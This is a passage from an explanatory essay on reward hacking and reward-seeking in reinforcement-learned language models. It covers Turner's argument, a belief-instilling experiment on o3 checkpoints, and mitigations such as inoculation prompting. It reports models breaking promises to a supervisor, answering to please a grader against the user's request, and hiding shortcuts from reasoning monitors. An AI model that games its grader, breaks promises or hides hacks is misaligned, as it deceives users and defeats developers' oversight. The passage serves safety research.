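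### Whether a reward has to withstand every input

None of these failures needed an exotic input. Google's policy took about one shortcut in nine silently before training made that more common, and ordinary language models already flatter and use playful metaphors. The meaningless strings that earned very high scores from a top-ranked reward model belong to a different class of error, and there is a good argument that such errors matter less than they seem to. The average reward of a policy changes with its parameters as

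$$\nabla J_r(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\, r(x,y)\, \nabla \log \pi(y \mid x).$$

The factor $\pi(y \mid x)$ is how often the policy writes the response. If the policy writes a string once in a trillion samples, a training run will almost certainly never sample it, so its score has no effect, however high. The formula for the best policy under a KL penalty reweights every possible response by its score, even those that training never samples, because it describes where perfect optimisation would end rather than the gradient steps that training takes.

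Turner (2022) argues in *Reward is not the optimization target* that reinforcement learning will not generally produce a reward optimizer, meaning an agent that reliably prefers reward without the completed task to the completed task without reward. His reason is that reward only strengthens the computations that led to it. Suppose a person presses a button to reward a robot each time it puts rubbish in a bin. The reward strengthens the robot's ability to recognise rubbish and its tendency to pick it up. The robot may later work out that it could press the button itself, but training has never strengthened a decision made to get the button pressed. It might also foresee that pressing the button would retrain it to care about buttons, so that less rubbish would reach the bin, which gives it a reason not to press.

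One objection is that training selects policies for high reward and should therefore produce policies that seek it. Turner replies that training selects just as strongly for everything that accompanies reward. If an agent earns reward only by reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, then selection for reward is equally selection for reaching red objects. Evolution selected animals for genetic fitness without producing animals that aim to maximise it. Some theorems guarantee that an agent will converge on the highest-reward policy, but they assume far more exploration than is possible for a real agent, since an AI that tried every action at least once would soon destroy itself.

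Turner concludes that researchers should stop looking for objectives that are "safe to maximize" and should ask which habits a reward builds. On this view, a reward has to strengthen the right things in the responses that the policy produces during training, but it does not have to withstand every input. This requirement is much weaker than that of the theorems on hackability, which require an exact scaled copy of the true reward.

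The creature words fit this picture well. A policy that aimed at a high score would have had no reason to mention goblins outside the Nerdy personality, because that reward did not apply there, whereas a habit would be likely to carry over. But the case also shows that the weaker demand is still hard to meet. If reward builds habits, a small, regular credit for something the policy already does can matter more than an enormous score for something it never writes.

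Turner limits his argument to methods such as PPO and says he had not yet analysed what happens when the agent starts as a pretrained language model. This gap matters because such a model has read a great deal about tests and the people who mark them. Turner accepts that if an agent already makes decisions for the sake of reward, success will strengthen that way of deciding, and that a wide range of tasks might favour it. Solving mazes and writing sonnets each strengthen their own skills, but thinking about reward could help with both.

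### Models that side with the grader

The evidence on this point comes from *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), which defines a model as reward-seeking to the extent that it represents its grader (the process that scores its outputs) and acts on what it believes the grader rewards. A policy can hack its reward without representing the grader, as the padding example showed, and a reward-seeking policy can behave impeccably as long as it believes that good behaviour scores well.

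Behaviour alone can't reveal reward-seeking when the grader rewards what the developer wants. Højmark and colleagues therefore changed what the model believed about its grader. They fine-tuned two copies of it on invented documents, such as news articles and academic papers, written as though certain facts were true. One copy learned that graders reward a feature $f$, for example a particular way of writing loops in code, while the developer prefers the opposite. The other copy learned the reverse. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, a shorter account of the same work, define the grader gap as

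$$\mathrm{rate}_f(G_f, D_{\neg f}) - \mathrm{rate}_f(G_{\neg f}, D_f),$$

where $G$ is what the grader rewards and $D$ what the developer prefers. Setting the two against each other rules out some innocent explanations. A copy that read only about the grader's taste for $f$ might use $f$ because the documents had brought it to mind, or because it assumed that users would want it too. Simply stating the grader's preference in the prompt does not work well, because capable models may recognise the test. One model chose to side with users and gave as its reason that graders would reward this.

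The researchers applied the method to several stages of a training run for OpenAI's o3 that aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. Across 14 coding evaluations, the average gap in the grader's favour tended to rise during training. When the documents set users, developers and a fictional European regulation against one another, the gaps changed comparatively little. In another test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool and could finish its task only by breaking the promise. It broke the promise at these rates:

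| Stage of training | Believes the grader rewards completing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late model's 87% was close to its rate before it read any of the documents. It seems to have acted from the start much as it would if it believed that graders reward finished tasks, though the experiment does not show that it held that belief. The 9% is no more reassuring, since the model's honesty depended on the reward it expected.

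Some behaviour came very close to Turner's definition of a reward optimizer. A user asked the late model for a random odd number, but the prompt also contained stray text about a grader that rewarded even numbers. The model reasoned that it should satisfy the grader and answered 4. Højmark and colleagues chose such transcripts for illustration, so the examples reveal little about how often this happens. But in targeted tests, the two o3 models took actions aimed at the grader in 39% to 42% of transcripts.

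To check the method, the researchers trained models to defer to users, to graders or to OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the gap always favoured the party the model had been trained to defer to. They also tested models that Redwood Research, a safety research group, had trained to hack their rewards. One of these, based on the open model gpt-oss-120b, had a grader gap of 86 points on a coding-style feature, compared with 33 for the original model. Another, based on Kimi K2.5, changed far less, which matched Redwood's impression that it had picked up hacking more weakly.

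The result may not hold for every training run. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried the method on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning on mechanically checked tasks, and did not find the effect. This was a course project on one model family, but it is useful because o3's intermediate versions are not public and few outsiders could repeat the original experiment. The o3 versions in that experiment also lacked the safety training that a released model would receive. Højmark and colleagues doubt that this training would remove reward-seeking, because a policy could learn what graders reward in the new situations and keep the same underlying tendency.

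A policy can therefore behave better or worse than the robustness of its reward would suggest. It can behave better if training never reaches the reward's errors. But even a reward that equals the true reward on every training task can produce a worse policy, because a policy that tries to do the task and one that tries to please the grader earn the same score. Training on that reward cannot favour the first, and the two may behave very differently where nobody is grading. If the reward does contain errors, a reward-seeking policy may not have to discover each one by chance, for the reason given earlier about a policy that can plan.

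### Which habits spread

Whether policies come to seek reward depends on how fast that tendency spreads compared with others. Betley (2026), in *Thinking About LLMs in Terms of Cognitive Patterns*, quotes a model that takes up Turner's rubbish-collecting example and treats each computation behind an agent's actions as something that gains or loses influence through selection. The simplest mathematical version assumes that training can adjust the probability of every response separately. Let $p$ be the share of responses that show some trait, and let $t = 1/\beta$ measure how strongly training optimises the score. Under the formula for the best policy,

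$$\frac{d}{dt}\,\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \bar r_{\text{with}} - \bar r_{\text{without}},$$

where the right-hand side is the average score of responses with the trait minus the average score of those without it. If answers with goblins score 0.1 higher on average, lowering $\beta$ to 0.1 multiplies the odds of a goblin by 2.7.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., 2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, develops a much fuller framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. It predicts that more varied training, with the same total compute, favours strategies that work across many environments, such as reward-seeking.

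Some invented numbers illustrate the reason. A trick that works in only one programming environment raises the score there by 1, while working out what the grader wants raises the score by 0.2 in every environment. If all the training takes place in that environment, the trick spreads five times as fast. If developers divide the same training among 20 environments, the trick adds only 0.05 on average, while attention to graders still adds 0.2 and so spreads four times as fast. Turner anticipated this with the mazes and sonnets. The result is awkward because adding variety is a standard remedy for policies that learn narrow tricks.

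Trying to do what the developer intended and trying to please the grader both work in every environment, so variety alone does not favor either. Tasks where the reward is wrong favor pleasing the grader, because only a policy that does so collects the extra score. Each error in credit therefore teaches a particular bad habit, such as hiding a shortcut, and also gives an advantage to policies that attend to the grader. Correcting the error removes that advantage, but it does not create an opposite one that would push a reward-seeking policy back toward what the developer intended.

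### Limiting what the policy learns from an error

If developers can't remove every error, they can try to limit what the policy learns from the ones that remain. Højmark and colleagues cite work in which training on overt reward hacking made models behave worse on unrelated prompts. The creature words also spread beyond their personality, but with less serious results. One countermeasure they discuss is inoculation prompting, in which the training prompt permits or asks for the hack. A policy that hacks is then following instructions, so rewarding the hack does less to teach it to defy them. The method helps only in part, and the policy can still generalise badly.

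GRAFT, a method from October 2026, also leaves the reward unchanged and confines what the policy learns from hacks that developers have detected. This fits Turner's view because it acts on the policy's habits rather than the score. But it depends on detection, and a detector that read the written reasoning in Google's run would have found a shrinking share of the hacks as training went on.
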